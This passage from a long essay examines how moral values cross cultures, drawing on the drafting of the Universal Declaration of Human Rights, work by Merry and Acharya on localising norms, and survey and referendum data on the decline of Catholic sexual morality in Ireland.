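Chang was more successful at keeping ideas out of the declaration. In October 1948 the draft said that people were endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted to add that they were made in the image of God. According to the minutes of the UN General Assembly Third Committee's *Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1948), Chang supported a Belgian proposal to delete "by nature", arguing that a declaration for everybody should not raise theological questions. He said that the Chinese, a large part of humanity, had their own ideals, such as good manners and consideration for others. He would not propose these, and he hoped his colleagues would show the same restraint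 about metaphysics. Columbia University's *Article 1* reports that the committee voted 29 to 4 to delete the phrase. Chang then tried to delete the whole clause on reason and conscience, even though "conscience" stood in for his own idea, but Charles Malik of Lebanon defended the clause.

Malik was a Greek Orthodox philosopher who had studied at Harvard and in Freiburg and admired Aquinas. On 13 December 1947 he proposed to call the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society", and to add that the Creator had endowed it with inalienable rights. The Soviet delegate objected that family life takes many forms, including polygamy, and that many people do not believe in God. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary Record of Thirty-Seventh Meeting* (1947) reports that the sentence describing the family passed by 9 votes to 5 and the sentence about the Creator was rejected by 9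 to 6. The description of the family is still in Article 16, where people can accept it with or without Malik's reasons.

Hansa Mehta of India, a women's rights campaigner, had objected the day before to the words "all men" and "like brothers" in Article 1, which she thought were out of date and could be read to exclude women. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the meeting, answered that "men" was generally accepted to include everybody. Mehta asked for "human beings" or "persons". The delegates kept the wording and voted for a note explaining that "men" meant all human beings, according to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of 34th meeting* (1947).

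Mehta first asked for "all human beings" in place of "all men", and historians often credit her with the final wording, "All human beings are born free and equal". In 1948 the UN's Commission on the Status of Women also pressed for a change. Mehta's persistence got rid of "all men", but the delegates adopted an Indian and British text that began "all people, men and women". National History Day's *The Gender Equality*, citing the historian Johannes Morsink, says that the secretariat then typed "all human beings" by mistake and nobody pointed it out.

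### The anthropologists' warning

A week after Chang's proposal about *ren*, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association finished a warning to the drafters, the *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). It asked how the declaration could avoid stating only the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that individuals develop through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures; that science has no method for ranking cultures; and that values are relative to the culture they come from. The board wrote that colonial powers had attacked other peoples' beliefs as superstitious and that, because "power carries its own conviction", some of those peoples had come to doubt themselves.

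The board was right to worry about who was represented, since most Africans and many Asians still lived under colonial rule and had no delegate. Even Chang and Malik represented their societies only loosely. Both had studied in the United States, and Roth notes that their governments, distracted by the Chinese civil war and the creation of Israel, mostly left them alone. To the charge that the two men were really Western, Roth replies that both combined many influences. That is fair, but it does not mean they spoke for ordinary people in their countries.

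The board's principle was weaker than its warning. If "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom", then a woman whose society defines freedom as belonging only to men has no grounds for complaint, and Mehta had no case. The board partly saw this problem, since it hoped "underlying cultural values" would restrain governments that oppressed their citizens or conquered other peoples. It did not say which values those were or what would happen if a culture lacked them.

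The American Anthropological Association's 1947 statement on human rights, written by Melville Herskovits, also predicted that a declaration modelled on earlier ones would not convince Indonesians, Africans, Indians or Chinese. In 1955, delegates from 29 Asian and African countries met in Bandung, Indonesia. They fully supported the human rights principles in the UN Charter but, as a compromise, only took note of the Universal Declaration as a common standard of achievement, rather than endorsing it. The delegates were political leaders with their own uses for human rights, above all against colonialism, so their position is limited evidence of what their citizens believed. The association has since changed its position. Its members adopted a declaration in 1999 that sets out a basis for working on human rights, and its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) treats the 1947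 text as the product of a particular moment.

### How local people remake a global idea

An international declaration has little effect on a village until somebody explains how it concerns the people there. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry called this work "vernacularization". In her account, activists, lawyers and social workers who know both the international and the local setting explain rights in terms that people already use and present people's grievances in the language of rights.

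Merry and Rachel Stern studied a 1994 campaign in Hong Kong. Women from long-settled families in the rural New Territories could not inherit land under Chinese customary law, which the British colonial government had preserved. Several complained that relatives had cheated them. Women's groups, academics and a legislator helped them present these complaints as cases of sex discrimination. The women demonstrated outside the legislature in farm hats and sang traditional laments with new words about injustice. An organisation of rural leaders protested that female inheritance would destroy their tradition. The legislature changed the law that year.

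Here the songs and hats were local, but the demand for equal inheritance regardless of sex stayed almost unchanged. Merry thought this was typical, and she described a dilemma. The more closely activists fit human rights to local beliefs, the more readily people will accept them, but the less the rights will challenge those beliefs.

The political scientist Amitav Acharya described a deeper kind of alteration, which he called "localization". Local leaders choose a foreign norm, remove the parts that conflict with their existing values, and combine the rest with those values. They are most likely to do so when the foreign norm can strengthen an existing institution without replacing its basic principles.

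Acharya compared two proposals to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose members gave priority to non-interference in one another's affairs. The first, "common security", came from Europe and held that states should seek safety with their rivals instead of against them. ASEAN governments initially resisted proposals to copy European institutions. Think tanks in the region then reworked the idea, leaving out formal obligations and keeping ASEAN's habit of informal consensus, and in 1994 the ASEAN Regional Forum opened with the United States, China and Russia among its members. The second proposal came from Thailand, which suggested in 1998 that members openly discuss one another's internal problems when these affected their neighbours. Most of the others refused because this would have made non-interference less important. Acharya's theory therefore explains why ideas are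 rejected as well as why they are accepted, although governments decided which local values counted.

### When one side is stronger

A sceptic will say that borrowing between unequal parties is really imposition. *Eight Substrates for a Possible Universal Axiology*, an E-International Relations essay that favours cultural borrowing, concedes that extreme differences in wealth and power hinder meaningful dialogue. The table applies the three questions to the modern cases.

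| Case | Could the borrowers refuse? | Did they alter it? | Did the lender change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Tolstoy | Yes | Greatly | Hardly; Tolstoy admired the campaign but already held his views |
| Universal Declaration | Governments could; colonised peoples had no say | Yes, in wording and justification | Somewhat; "men" and "nature" went |
| Inheritance in Hong Kong | The women could; village leaders could not | In presentation more than substance | No clear sign |
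| ASEAN and security | Yes, and they refused the second proposal | Greatly | Outside powers joined on ASEAN's terms |

The fact that people altered a value they borrowed is poor evidence, on its own, that they borrowed it freely. Enslaved people in the American South remade their owners' Christianity around the escape of the Israelites from Egypt, and nobody would call that a free exchange. Lenders can also change while they dominate the borrowers, as colonisers often did. Judging whether an exchange was free therefore depends mainly on the first question, which is the hardest to answer because almost any refusal has some bad consequence.

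The best evidence is what happened to those who refused. Eight states abstained on the Universal Declaration and none voted against it. EBSCO reports that South Africa objected to its provisions on race, Saudi Arabia to those on women and on changing one's religion, and the Soviet bloc to the low priority it gave economic rights. Abstaining did them little harm, partly because the declaration was not legally binding. Refusal was much harder for Kikuyu Christians who rejected the missions' rule on circumcision, because they had to leave their churches and build new schools.

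The sceptic can go further and argue that power shapes what people want. Someone who has learned to despise her own way of life will not want to refuse, so she will pass the test. This is a real weakness in the test, and it may affect the case of the Urapmin, who sought out a foreign religion unasked. Looking at what people keep after independence is again only a partial test, since by then they may hold the value out of habit.

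But the objection goes too far if it treats every borrowing across a gap in power as imposition. King's movement, in the richest country in the world, borrowed its method from Gandhi, who had been a colonial subject. The power that matters most to a borrower may also lie within their own society. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an "untouchable" caste and oversaw the drafting of India's constitution, studied at Columbia University under John Dewey, the philosopher who also taught Chang. He made liberty, equality and fraternity his creed and used them to oppose the caste hierarchy, which Indians had maintained for centuries before the British came. In a 1954 radio talk, he said he had learned these values from the Buddha, not from the French Revolution.

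## Ireland: how Catholic sexual morality rose and lost its authority

For much of the twentieth century, Ireland was the only Western country whose laws banned abortion, divorce and the sale of contraceptives. In 2015 it became the first country to legalise same-sex marriage by popular vote. By then, Catholic sexual morality had lost its authority. Most of the habits and laws that had given it such force in Ireland dated from the century after 1850, although the Church's teaching was older and the morality is often called "traditional".

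### Land, marriage and Mass

Before the Great Famine of 1845–1852, many Irish parents divided their land among their sons, who could then marry young and live on a small plot. The Famine killed about a million people and drove at least as many abroad. Afterwards, farmers increasingly left the whole farm to one son, who often waited into his thirties to take it over. One daughter might get a dowry, and the other children emigrated or stayed single. By 1911 about a quarter of women around the age of fifty had never married.

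This system gave farming families a practical reason to be strict about sex, since a child born outside marriage could complicate an inheritance or ruin a daughter's chance of a match. But Irish Protestants also married late, so Catholic teaching alone can't explain the pattern.

Irish Catholics also became more observant in the same decades. The historian Emmet Larkin called the change between 1850 and 1875 a "devotional revolution". Paul Cullen, who became archbishop of Dublin in 1852, tightened discipline among the clergy and promoted regular Mass, confession and the rosary. Estimates for the 1830s suggest that in many Irish-speaking rural districts fewer than half of Catholics went to Mass on a given Sunday. By the end of the century, about nine in ten Irish Catholics did. Some of this rise came from a change in the makeup of the population, because the Famine hit poor labourers hardest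 and they had been among the least regular attenders. Other historians think the reform began well before the Famine and prefer to call it an evolution.

Catholics also had worldly reasons to become more devout. According to the sociologist Tom Inglis, in *The Rock in Rough Weather*, the Church was the main means of becoming middle class. The title of his earlier book, *Moral Monopoly* (1987), describes the Church's position. It ran most of the schools and many of the hospitals and welfare homes, so it had no serious competitor in teaching people what a good life was. Ó Corráin's *The Catholic Church, the State and Society in Independent Ireland, 1922-2022* adds that, in Inglis's account, a reputation as a good Catholic helped people gain money, position and influence, and mothers passed the faith on to their children. Such a monopoly can survive a fair amount of private doubt because it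 rewards people for hiding their doubts (preference falsification).

The monopoly covered morals more than politics. Governments sometimes ignored the bishops, even on moral questions. In 1947 the bishops suggested bringing back wartime travel permits to reduce emigration by women, whose morals they thought were in danger abroad, but the government did not do so. Nor did it impose the midnight closing time they wanted for all dance halls in 1952.

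### Writing the code into law

Catholics made up 92.6% of the population of the new Irish Free State in 1926, and its politicians soon wrote much of the Church's sexual morality into law:

- Parliament introduced film censorship in 1923 and censorship of publications in 1929.
- In 1925 it closed the only route to a full divorce, which was a private bill in parliament. The constitution of 1937 then banned divorce altogether.
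- In 1935 it banned the import and sale of contraceptives.

Ó Corráin points out that all the main Christian churches broadly favoured these measures, and that other countries had censorship too. Ireland's was stricter and lasted longer, and the state did not relax its rules on publications until 1967. The new state also kept the British Victorian statutes that made abortion and sex between men crimes, much as India kept Section 377.

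A person born in 1920 was therefore older than most of the distinctively Irish laws. Voters put the ban on abortion, one of the best-known, into the constitution only in 1983.

### What the code demanded and who enforced it

The code confined sex to marriage, ruled out contraception even within marriage, and condemned divorce, abortion and homosexual acts. Sermons and bishops' letters also warned constantly against immodest dress, "evil literature" and films. Ó Corráin notes that the laws of the period concentrated on sexual morality and the family and largely ignored other moral questions, which suggests how highly chastity ranked among the virtues.

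The police played only a small part in enforcing this. In Inglis's account, people feared being shamed and shunned, and gossip was one of the main means of control. Unmarried women who became pregnant had the most to fear. In the 1920s the state abolished the workhouses and turned many into county homes, which took in unmarried mothers along with the elderly and the sick. Religious orders ran most of the separate mother and baby homes, where many women gave birth and then lost their children to adoption.

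In 2021 an official commission of investigation reported on 18 of these institutions. About 56,000 unmarried mothers and 57,000 children had passed through them between 1922 and 1998, and about 9,000 of the children had died. The commission held the children's fathers and the women's own families mainly responsible for the harsh treatment, and said that the state and the churches had supported and condoned it. Many survivors rejected this conclusion because the state and the churches had put heavy pressure on families.

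Even when the code's authority was at its height, people often broke it. In 1931 the Carrigan committee told the government that sexual offences, including offences against children, were widespread, and the government suppressed its report. An internal memorandum drew "the obvious conclusion" that ordinary decency and the influence of religion had failed, and advised against making this widely known. Ireland's reputation for chastity in the 1930s is therefore poor evidence of how people behaved.

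### Laws and referendums

Parliament and the courts dismantled the rules on contraception in stages. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the right of Mary McGee, a married mother whose doctor had warned her against another pregnancy, to import a contraceptive for her own use. A 1979 act legalised contraceptives, but only on prescription and for "bona fide" family planning. The health minister, Charles Haughey, called it "an Irish solution to an Irish problem". From 1985 adults could buy condoms without a prescription, and further acts in 1992 and 1993 removed most of the remaining limits. Parliament also abolished illegitimacy as a legal status in 1987 and decriminalised sex between men in 1993.

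Changes to the constitution need a referendum, so the results show how people voted on the other questions and when. The table gives percentages of valid votes, calculated from the official counts on referendum.ie.

| Year | Proposal | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Remove the Church's "special position" | 84.4% | 50.7% |
| 1983 | Protect the right to life of the unborn | 66.9% | 53.7% |
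| 1986 | Allow divorce | 36.5% | 60.8% |
| 1992 | Exclude risk of suicide as a ground for abortion | 34.6% | 68.2% |
| 1992 | Protect freedom to travel for an abortion | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| 1992 | Allow information about abortion abroad | 59.9% | 68.1% |
| 1995 | Allow divorce | 50.3% | 62.2% |
| 2002 | Exclude risk of suicide as a ground for abortion | 49.6% | 42.9% |
| 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62.1% | 60.5% |
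| 2018 | Repeal the 1983 amendment | 66.4% | 64.1% |
| 2019 | Ease the conditions for divorce | 82.1% | 50.8% |
| 2024 | Recognise families not founded on marriage | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| 2024 | Replace the clause on mothers' duties in the home | 26.1% | 44.4% |

The first vote removed a clause in the 1937 constitution that recognised the "special position" of the Catholic Church as the guardian of the faith of most citizens. Breen and Macmillan, in *Saints, Scholars, Sceptics and Secularists*, date its removal to 1975, but according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Fifth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 1972*, people voted to remove it on 7 December 1972, and the president signed the change into law on 5 January 1973.

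The majority for the constitutional ban on abortion in 1983 was almost the same size as the majority for repealing it in 2018. The votes in between are harder to interpret. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in the "X case" that a pregnant fourteen-year-old at risk of suicide could lawfully have an abortion. Governments twice asked voters to exclude risk of suicide as a ground for abortion. Voters refused both times, although Ó Corráin writes as if they had agreed. Some of the No votes came from opponents of abortion who thought the proposals were not strict enough, so the results were not simply liberal victories.

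Support for divorce grew more steadily. It rose by almost 14 percentage points between the 1986 and 1995 referendums, though the second proposal passed by only 9,114 votes, according to referendum.ie. By 2019, easing divorce was so uncontroversial that local and European elections largely overshadowed the campaign, as Keenan describes in *The divorce referendum 2019*. But the 2019 referendum was about waiting periods, so the 82% in favour is not directly comparable with the earlier results.

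Voters rejected two constitutional amendments in 2024, though apparently not because they wanted to return to the old morality. One amendment would have recognised families founded on "other durable relationships" as well as on marriage. The other would have replaced a clause about mothers' "duties in the home" with one about care within families. The Conversation's *Irish families have changed* reports that No voters in an exit poll cited a lack of clarity and mistrust of the government. CIVICUS's interview *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need* argues that many No voters had voted Yes in 2015 and 2018.

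The official counts make that argument plausible. About 1,022,000 people voted against the family amendment in 2024, compared with 734,000 against same-sex marriage in 2015. So at least 287,000 of the No votes in 2024 came from people who had voted Yes in 2015 or had not cast a valid vote. The counts do not show how many came from each group. After the two defeats, the constitution still says that the family is founded on marriage, although a large share of Irish parents are not married.

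### What people said they believed

In a national survey in 1973–74, often more than 80% of respondents said they fully accepted the Church's principal teachings. Inglis finds this remarkable, since they could have chosen "accept with difficulty" or "partly accept/partly reject". He suspects that people may always have had doubts and have since become more willing to express them. If so, some of the later change in these answers reflects the end of preference falsification.

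Opinion on sexual rules had shifted by 1977, when the Jesuit sociologist Mícheál Mac Gréil found that 63% of respondents disagreed that artificial contraception was always wrong. At the time, selling contraceptives was still illegal, and almost everyone still went to Mass every week. In the same survey, 43% wanted to decriminalise homosexuality. Parliament decriminalised it in 1993.

*Changes in Roman Catholic Beliefs and Practices in Ireland* (Ó Féich and O'Connell, 2015) analyses survey answers from 3,810 Irish Catholics between 1981 and 2008. The answers come from the European Values Study, which uses the same questions in many countries. The last three rows of the table give average ratings from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified).

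| Irish Catholics | 1981 | 1990 | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend church at least weekly | 85.1% | 84.8% | 71.1% | 49.6% |
| Believe in God | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Find the Church's answers to moral problems adequate | 55.2% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 42.2% |
| Find its answers to family problems adequate | 51.2% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 34.0% |
| Homosexuality | 2.75 | 3.00 | 4.09 | 5.05 |
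| Divorce | 3.21 | 3.99 | 4.52 | 5.14 |
| Abortion | 1.65 | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.97 |

The Church lost moral authority before it lost its congregations. In 1981, when 85% of Catholics went to Mass every week, only about half thought that the Church had adequate answers to family problems. By 1990 that share had dropped by 15 points, but attendance had hardly changed. Belief in God barely fell. Many people evidently kept their religion but stopped taking moral direction from the clergy.

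The partial recovery in trust between 1999 and 2008 is puzzling, and the departure of disaffected Catholics could explain at most about two of the ten points. Departures could have raised the figures because the table covers only people who still called themselves Catholic, but Catholics fell only from about 89% to 83% of Irish respondents in those years. The two-point estimate assumes that everybody who left had thought the Church's moral answers inadequate. Ó Féich and O'Connell suggest that the decline in authority may have been bottoming out.

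In 2008, Catholics still placed abortion close to the "never justified" end of the scale. In 2017, a Pew Research Center survey found that 66% of Irish adults thought abortion should be legal in most or all cases, which almost matched the result of the 2018 vote. The two surveys used different questions and populations, so they do not show that opinion changed dramatically in nine years. A person can think abortion is rarely justified and still not want to ban it. The bishops had drawn this distinction in 1973, when they acknowledged that the state need not prohibit everything the Church considers wrong.

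Pew also found that 76% of adults under 35 wanted abortion to be legal in most or all cases, compared with 42% of those aged 55 and over. Church attendance predicted people's views even better than age did, while identifying as Christian made no difference. Even among those who went to church at least once or twice a month, only 54% wanted abortion to be illegal in most or all cases. Support for same-sex marriage was also 66%.

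### Births outside marriage

Having a child outside marriage, for which women had once been sent to institutions, became an ordinary way to start a family. Births outside marriage made up 4% of all births in 1977, about 12% in 1988, 31.4% in 2005 and 43% in 2022.

The low figure for 1977 somewhat exaggerates how closely people had followed the code. Some couples married quickly when the woman became pregnant, and some women went to England to give birth or, after Britain legalised abortion in 1967, to end the pregnancy. Clinics in England and Wales recorded more than 6,600 patients with Irish addresses in 2001, the peak year. The later figures include many couples who live together for years and regard themselves as a family, so they are better evidence of the declining importance of marriage than of casual sex.

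Divorce has remained fairly uncommon. Ó Corráin gives a rate of 4.7% for the whole population in 2016 and 4.1% among Catholics, which suggests that many people who voted to allow divorce did not plan to get divorced themselves.

### Who still goes to Mass

The widest gap between generations is in church attendance. Breen and Macmillan report that between 88% and 96% of each age group attended weekly in 1981. In 2018, about 12.5% of the youngest group and 64.3% of the oldest did. Three-quarters of the youngest group went less than once a month.

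Breen and Macmillan's figures for 1981 are probably a little too high. Ó Féich and O'Connell used the same survey and found that 85.1% of all Catholics attended weekly. That average is lower than Breen and Macmillan's figure for every group, so both sets of figures cannot be right. Breen and Macmillan may have included people who attended less than weekly. The discrepancy is small compared with the later fall in attendance.

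Breen and Macmillan also cite a survey from the first COVID-19 lockdown, in the spring of 2020, in which 2.2% of people aged 18 to 25 and 17.7% of those over 65 attended services weekly. Most services had moved online by then, so these figures are a poor guide to how often people normally attended.

Ireland is still more observant than most of Europe. In surveys from 2014 and 2016, 36% of Irish adults attended a service at least once a week, compared with an average of 12.8% across 22 countries. Irish Catholics have also kept the Church's ceremonies far more than its rules. In 2008, 98.5% of them thought it important to mark a death with a religious service, and Inglis reported in 2017 that two-thirds of couples still married in church. But the share of people who call themselves Catholic in the census fell from 93% in 1981 to 78% in 2016 and 69% in 2022.

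Since 2025, commentators in several Western countries, including Ireland, have claimed that young people are returning to religion. Even a doubling of the youngest group's 2018 rate of weekly attendance would not restore the old pattern, because it would bring the rate to only 25%, well under half that of the oldest group in 2018. A rise in adult baptisms, or in the number of young people who call themselves religious, would be weaker evidence of a return to that pattern than a rise in attendance. Fuller churches would not necessarily bring back the sexual code either, because many regular churchgoers already rejected its rule on abortion in 2017.

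## Ireland: which causes explain the change

Irish Catholics stopped taking moral direction from their clergy well before they stopped going to Mass, so a cause of one decline may explain little of the other.

### Prosperity, schools and women's work

In *Unholy Catholic Ireland*, the anthropologist Hugh Turpin argues that Ireland would have secularised as it grew richer, like the rest of Western Europe, even without scandals. The timing supports him only in part. Growth began around 1960, but Ireland remained one of the poorest countries in Western Europe until the boom of the 1990s. The boom may have helped reduce church attendance, but it came too late to explain why most people already rejected the Church's absolute ban on contraception by 1977.

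Schooling has a similar problem as an explanation. Ó Corráin reports that better-educated people in the 1977 survey were less likely to accept Church teaching. But secondary education became free only in 1967, so the first pupils to benefit were about 22 at the time, and most of the dissenters had left school before the reform. The schools were also overwhelmingly Catholic, and the Church still controls about 90% of primary schools.

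Married women entered paid work later still. In the 1980s, Mahon's *Women's Rights and Catholicism in Ireland* described their participation in the labour force as the lowest in Europe. Paid work probably had its main effect through the next generation. Inglis credits mothers with passing on the faith, and argues that the Church lost an important source of control once women could gain standing through jobs and public life.

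Family strategy changed earlier. When a son had to wait to inherit the farm before he could marry, chastity before marriage was the rule that was hard to keep. As jobs in towns made people less dependent on land, more couples married young and struggled to avoid having more children than they could support. Births fell from about four per woman in the mid-1960s to about two by 1990, although the law restricted contraceptives for most of that time.

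### The pope's letter on contraception

Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on artificial contraception in July 1968, in the encyclical *Humanae Vitae*. Many Irish Catholics had expected him to relax it, since most of his advisory commission favoured change, and some had not waited for his decision. *Debates on family planning and the contraceptive pill in the Irish magazine* (Kelly, 2021) quotes a Dublin gynaecologist who said in March 1968 that very few doctors would now refuse a woman the pill.

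Kelly's later work, *The Catholic Church, ‘Sympathetic’ Priests and Religious Influences on Family Planning Practices* (2023), quotes a mother of four from Wexford who told a newspaper that without the pill she would have to abstain from sex completely, and that this would make a mockery of her marriage, "which is, after all, a sacrament". She was using one Catholic value against another. James Good, a priest who taught medical ethics in Cork, rejected the encyclical on the day it appeared. His bishop stopped him from preaching and hearing confessions. Other priests kept quiet in public but gave absolution to women who used contraception.

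In 1969 the journalist Dorine Rohan predicted that Catholics would divide into those who obeyed the Church on contraception, those who used it and gave up the sacraments, and those who used it and kept their religion but avoided confession. The last group closely resembles the Catholics in the 1981 survey, who went to church in large numbers but doubted the Church's advice on family life. Couples who decided that the pope was wrong about contraception in their own marriage had a precedent for deciding other moral questions themselves.

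Kelly relies on letters and interviews, so she can't tell how common each response was, and many of the older people she describes felt deep guilt about using contraception. Still, this cause fits the early dissent better than any other, because it arose at the right time, among practising Catholics, and concerned the rule they were rejecting.

### Television, Britain and Strasbourg

Ó Corráin calls the national television service, launched at the end of 1961, the most significant instrument of modernisation. *Foucault Bourdieu and the Field of Irish Sexuality* describes how people who had once confessed privately to priests began to discuss their pleasures and problems in the media. When fifteen-year-old Ann Lovett died in 1984 after giving birth alone beside a shrine to the Virgin Mary, listeners wrote to Gay Byrne's radio programme about pregnancies they had hidden for decades. The programme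 broadcast their letters, and listeners who had thought their own family's secret unusual learned that other families had similar ones.

But Mass attendance stayed above 80% for nearly three decades after television arrived, so broadcasting is better understood as a means of spreading dissent than as its source.

Emigration could have weakened the code or protected it. Around 400,000 more people left than arrived in the 1950s, many of them for Britain. But people had been leaving in large numbers since the Famine, including the decades when devotion was rising, so emigration alone can't have undermined the code. It probably protected the code for a time, because the people with most reason to object, such as gay men and pregnant single women, could go to England. In the 1970s the flow reversed, and returning emigrants brought back experience of a more permissive society, but nobody has a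 good measure of how much they influenced their neighbours.

The clearest case of outside pressure is *Norris v. Ireland*. David Norris, a university lecturer, challenged the Victorian laws against sex between men, and the Irish Supreme Court rejected his case in 1983 by three votes to two. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eight votes to six that the laws violated his right to a private life, and Parliament repealed them in 1993. Since 43% of people had already favoured decriminalisation in 1977, the European ruling probably had more influence on when the law changed than on whether it changed.

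*How Gay Marriage Came to Ireland*, a First Things essay by a conservative Catholic critic of the 2015 vote, attributes this reform to the European Union, but the court belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate body. The essay does recognise that the court never required Ireland to allow abortion or same-sex marriage, so the court's rulings cannot explain the two most famous votes.

### Campaigns and their money

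In the 1970s feminists went to Northern Ireland to buy contraceptives and brought them back in public defiance of the law. *Contraception champions*, in Maclean's, describes opposing the Church at that time as "socially daring and politically suicidal". Politicians did move slowly, but the 1983 campaign for a constitutional ban on abortion suggests that the Church's endorsement was already losing its value. The sociologist Tony Fahey reports in *Social Justice and the Secularisation of Catholic Ethics in Ireland* that one of the campaign's organisers warned it would be the "kiss of death" for activists to look like mouthpieces of the bishops. The campaigners kept their distance from the hierarchy and won two to one, nine years before the first great scandal.

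Critics of the 2015 vote point to American money. First Things reports that Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation set up by the businessman Chuck Feeney, gave $4.7 million to the Gay and Lesbian Equality Network between 2005 and 2011. That is a large sum in a small country, and it may well have brought the referendum forward. But more than half of the rise in Irish Catholics' acceptance of homosexuality between 1981 and 2008 had happened by 1999, before the foundation began its projects in the Republic in 2001. First Things also reports that only 17% of voters intended to vote No a few months before the referendum, compared with 38% who did on the day, which is odd if expensive campaigning created the majority.

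### What the abuse scandals changed

In May 1992 newspapers revealed that Éamonn Casey, the bishop of Galway, had a son. Reports followed that priests had abused children, and then that bishops had protected those priests. The Murphy Report of 2009 found that the Dublin archdiocese had put secrecy, its reputation and its assets ahead of children's welfare. Three other official reports between 2005 and 2011 described abuse or its mishandling in other dioceses and in Church-run institutions.

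Breen and Macmillan think the scandals may have accelerated religious decline but did not cause it. The dates support this view in the case of moral authority. The number of priests, monks and nuns had been falling since 1968, and confidence in the Church's moral answers fell slightly more in the 1980s than in the 1990s.

Church attendance, by contrast, fell almost entirely after 1990. It had slipped from over 90% in 1971 (Kelsey Robbins, *Remaking Irish Catholicism*, 2021) to about 85% in 1981, then held steady until 1990. Fahey also dates the decline in religious practice to the 1990s. The scandals could therefore have driven many people from church, but the economic boom and the arrival of less devout generations came in the same years.

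Turpin argues that Catholic belief in Ireland had become thin and conformist before the worst revelations. At his Catholic secondary school in the early 1990s, boys who were bored by religion still turned on anyone who questioned it aloud. In his account, the scandals gave people who had already drifted away a moral reason to say so, rather than driving out the devout directly. People had once seen skipping Mass as a lapse, but now staying Catholic could look like complicity. One woman told him she was disgusted by her niece's baptism, which she called "a vote to keep the reins in the hands of the Church".

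In 2017 he surveyed 247 adults who had been baptised Catholic, matching the sample to the population by age, sex and class. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* (Turpin and Willard, 2022) divides them into three groups. The scores in the table are averages on seven-point scales.

| | Catholics who accept Church teaching | Catholics who reject it | Ex-Catholics |
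|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 39% | 24% | 36% |
| Parents' religious practice | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Average guess at the share of priests who had abused children | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| Believe in God | 99% | 100% | 23% |
| Agreement with the Church on moral questions | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The guesses are far higher than the rates found by inquiries in other countries (about 4% of American priests faced allegations over half a century), so Turpin and Willard treat them as a measure of contempt for the clergy. People with more contempt were more likely to reject the Church's teaching, whether or not they still called themselves Catholic, but contempt did not predict disbelief in God. People whose parents seldom practised what the Church preached were more likely to leave it altogether.

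It also did not predict disagreement with Catholic morality when people were compared with others in the same group. This supports the view that people had stopped accepting the sexual code for other reasons. But if scandal had moved people from one group to another, a comparison within groups would miss that effect. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether contempt led people to leave or grew after they left.

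An experiment can establish which way causation runs, at least for small effects. In *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018) told 185 Irish Catholics that the study was testing memory for news stories. They randomly assigned each participant to read about a priest who died for others, an unrepentant abusive priest whose superiors were complicit, or cookery. Participants then took a timed word-sorting test of unspoken belief and answered questionnaires on their faith and Catholic identity. Neither story about priests made a significant difference. On the general belief scale, readers of the abuse story averaged 38.6 and readers of the cookery story 37.8.

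One article is little exposure for people who had lived through more than twenty years of such news. Everyone in the experiment also still identified as Catholic, so it excluded anyone the scandals might have driven out of the Church. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had probably found ways of coping, such as blaming a few bad priests. The result is evidence against the idea that each revelation destroys some faith, but it shows little about the effect of the whole series.

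The census fits Turpin's account better. The number of people who ticked "No religion" rose from 256,000 in 2011 to 736,000 in 2022, according to Position Papers' *A UCD Sociologist Writes About His Lost Faith*. This rise came after the 2009 reports, but attendance had already been falling for years before them. Part of the increase recorded in 2022 may be due to a change in the question, which that year asked for a person's religion, "if any".

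The scandals may have mattered most in politics. In 2011 the prime minister, Enda Kenny, a practising Catholic, denounced the Vatican in parliament for obstructing an inquiry into abuse. A prime minister in 1981 would have been very unlikely to do this. By the time of the votes on marriage and abortion, bishops who spoke about protecting children or the family were addressing voters who knew about the scandals.

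### Slow opinion and sudden events

Generational replacement accounts for a good part of the change. Well over half of the people who could vote on abortion in 2018 had been too young to vote in 1983. Support for legal abortion was 34 points higher among adults under 35 than among those over 55. If the new voters differed from the voters they replaced by about that much, replacement would explain roughly 20 of the 33 points by which support for the ban fell.

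Generational replacement can't explain the whole change. Support for divorce rose by 14 points in the nine years to 1995. Even if a fifth of the electorate had been new, the new voters would have had to be about 70 points more favourable than the people they replaced to produce that rise. Some older voters must have changed their minds, perhaps for practical reasons. Garret FitzGerald, prime minister at the time of the 1986 vote, thought that worries about property had done more to defeat divorce than pressure from the clergy. Older people also changed their religious habits. By 2018 weekly Mass attendance in the oldest group was well below the 1981 average for all Catholics, though illness must explain some of that.

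Three events made the harm done by the abortion ban visible. The X case began in February 1992, when the attorney general obtained an order to stop a fourteen-year-old, pregnant through rape, from having an abortion in England. People marched in protest, and the Supreme Court lifted the order. This happened before the news about Bishop Casey. In October 2012 Savita Halappanavar, a 31-year-old dentist, died of sepsis in a Galway hospital. She was miscarrying and had asked for a termination, but staff refused while the foetus had a heartbeat. Inquiries also found that they had been slow to recognise the infection. The next year, Parliament passed a law that allowed abortion to save a woman's life. In 2014 and 2017, news of the burials of infants at a former mother and baby home in Tuam revived public argument about the treatment of unmarried mothers.

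Events like these may change what people are willing to say about abortion, even if they change few opinions about abortion in general. Many families had kept quiet about a journey to England for an abortion. When a named woman's husband described her death on the news, keeping quiet became harder to defend and speaking less risky.

The citizens' assemblies changed politicians' estimate of public opinion, as learning the true level of support did for the husbands in Riyadh. In 2013, a convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens and 33 politicians backed same-sex marriage by 79%. Another assembly, of 99 citizens and a judge, heard from doctors, lawyers and women affected by the abortion ban. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, further than most party leaders had dared to go. The assembly probably did not create the majority for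 repeal, since Pew's survey found much the same majority before the referendum campaign.

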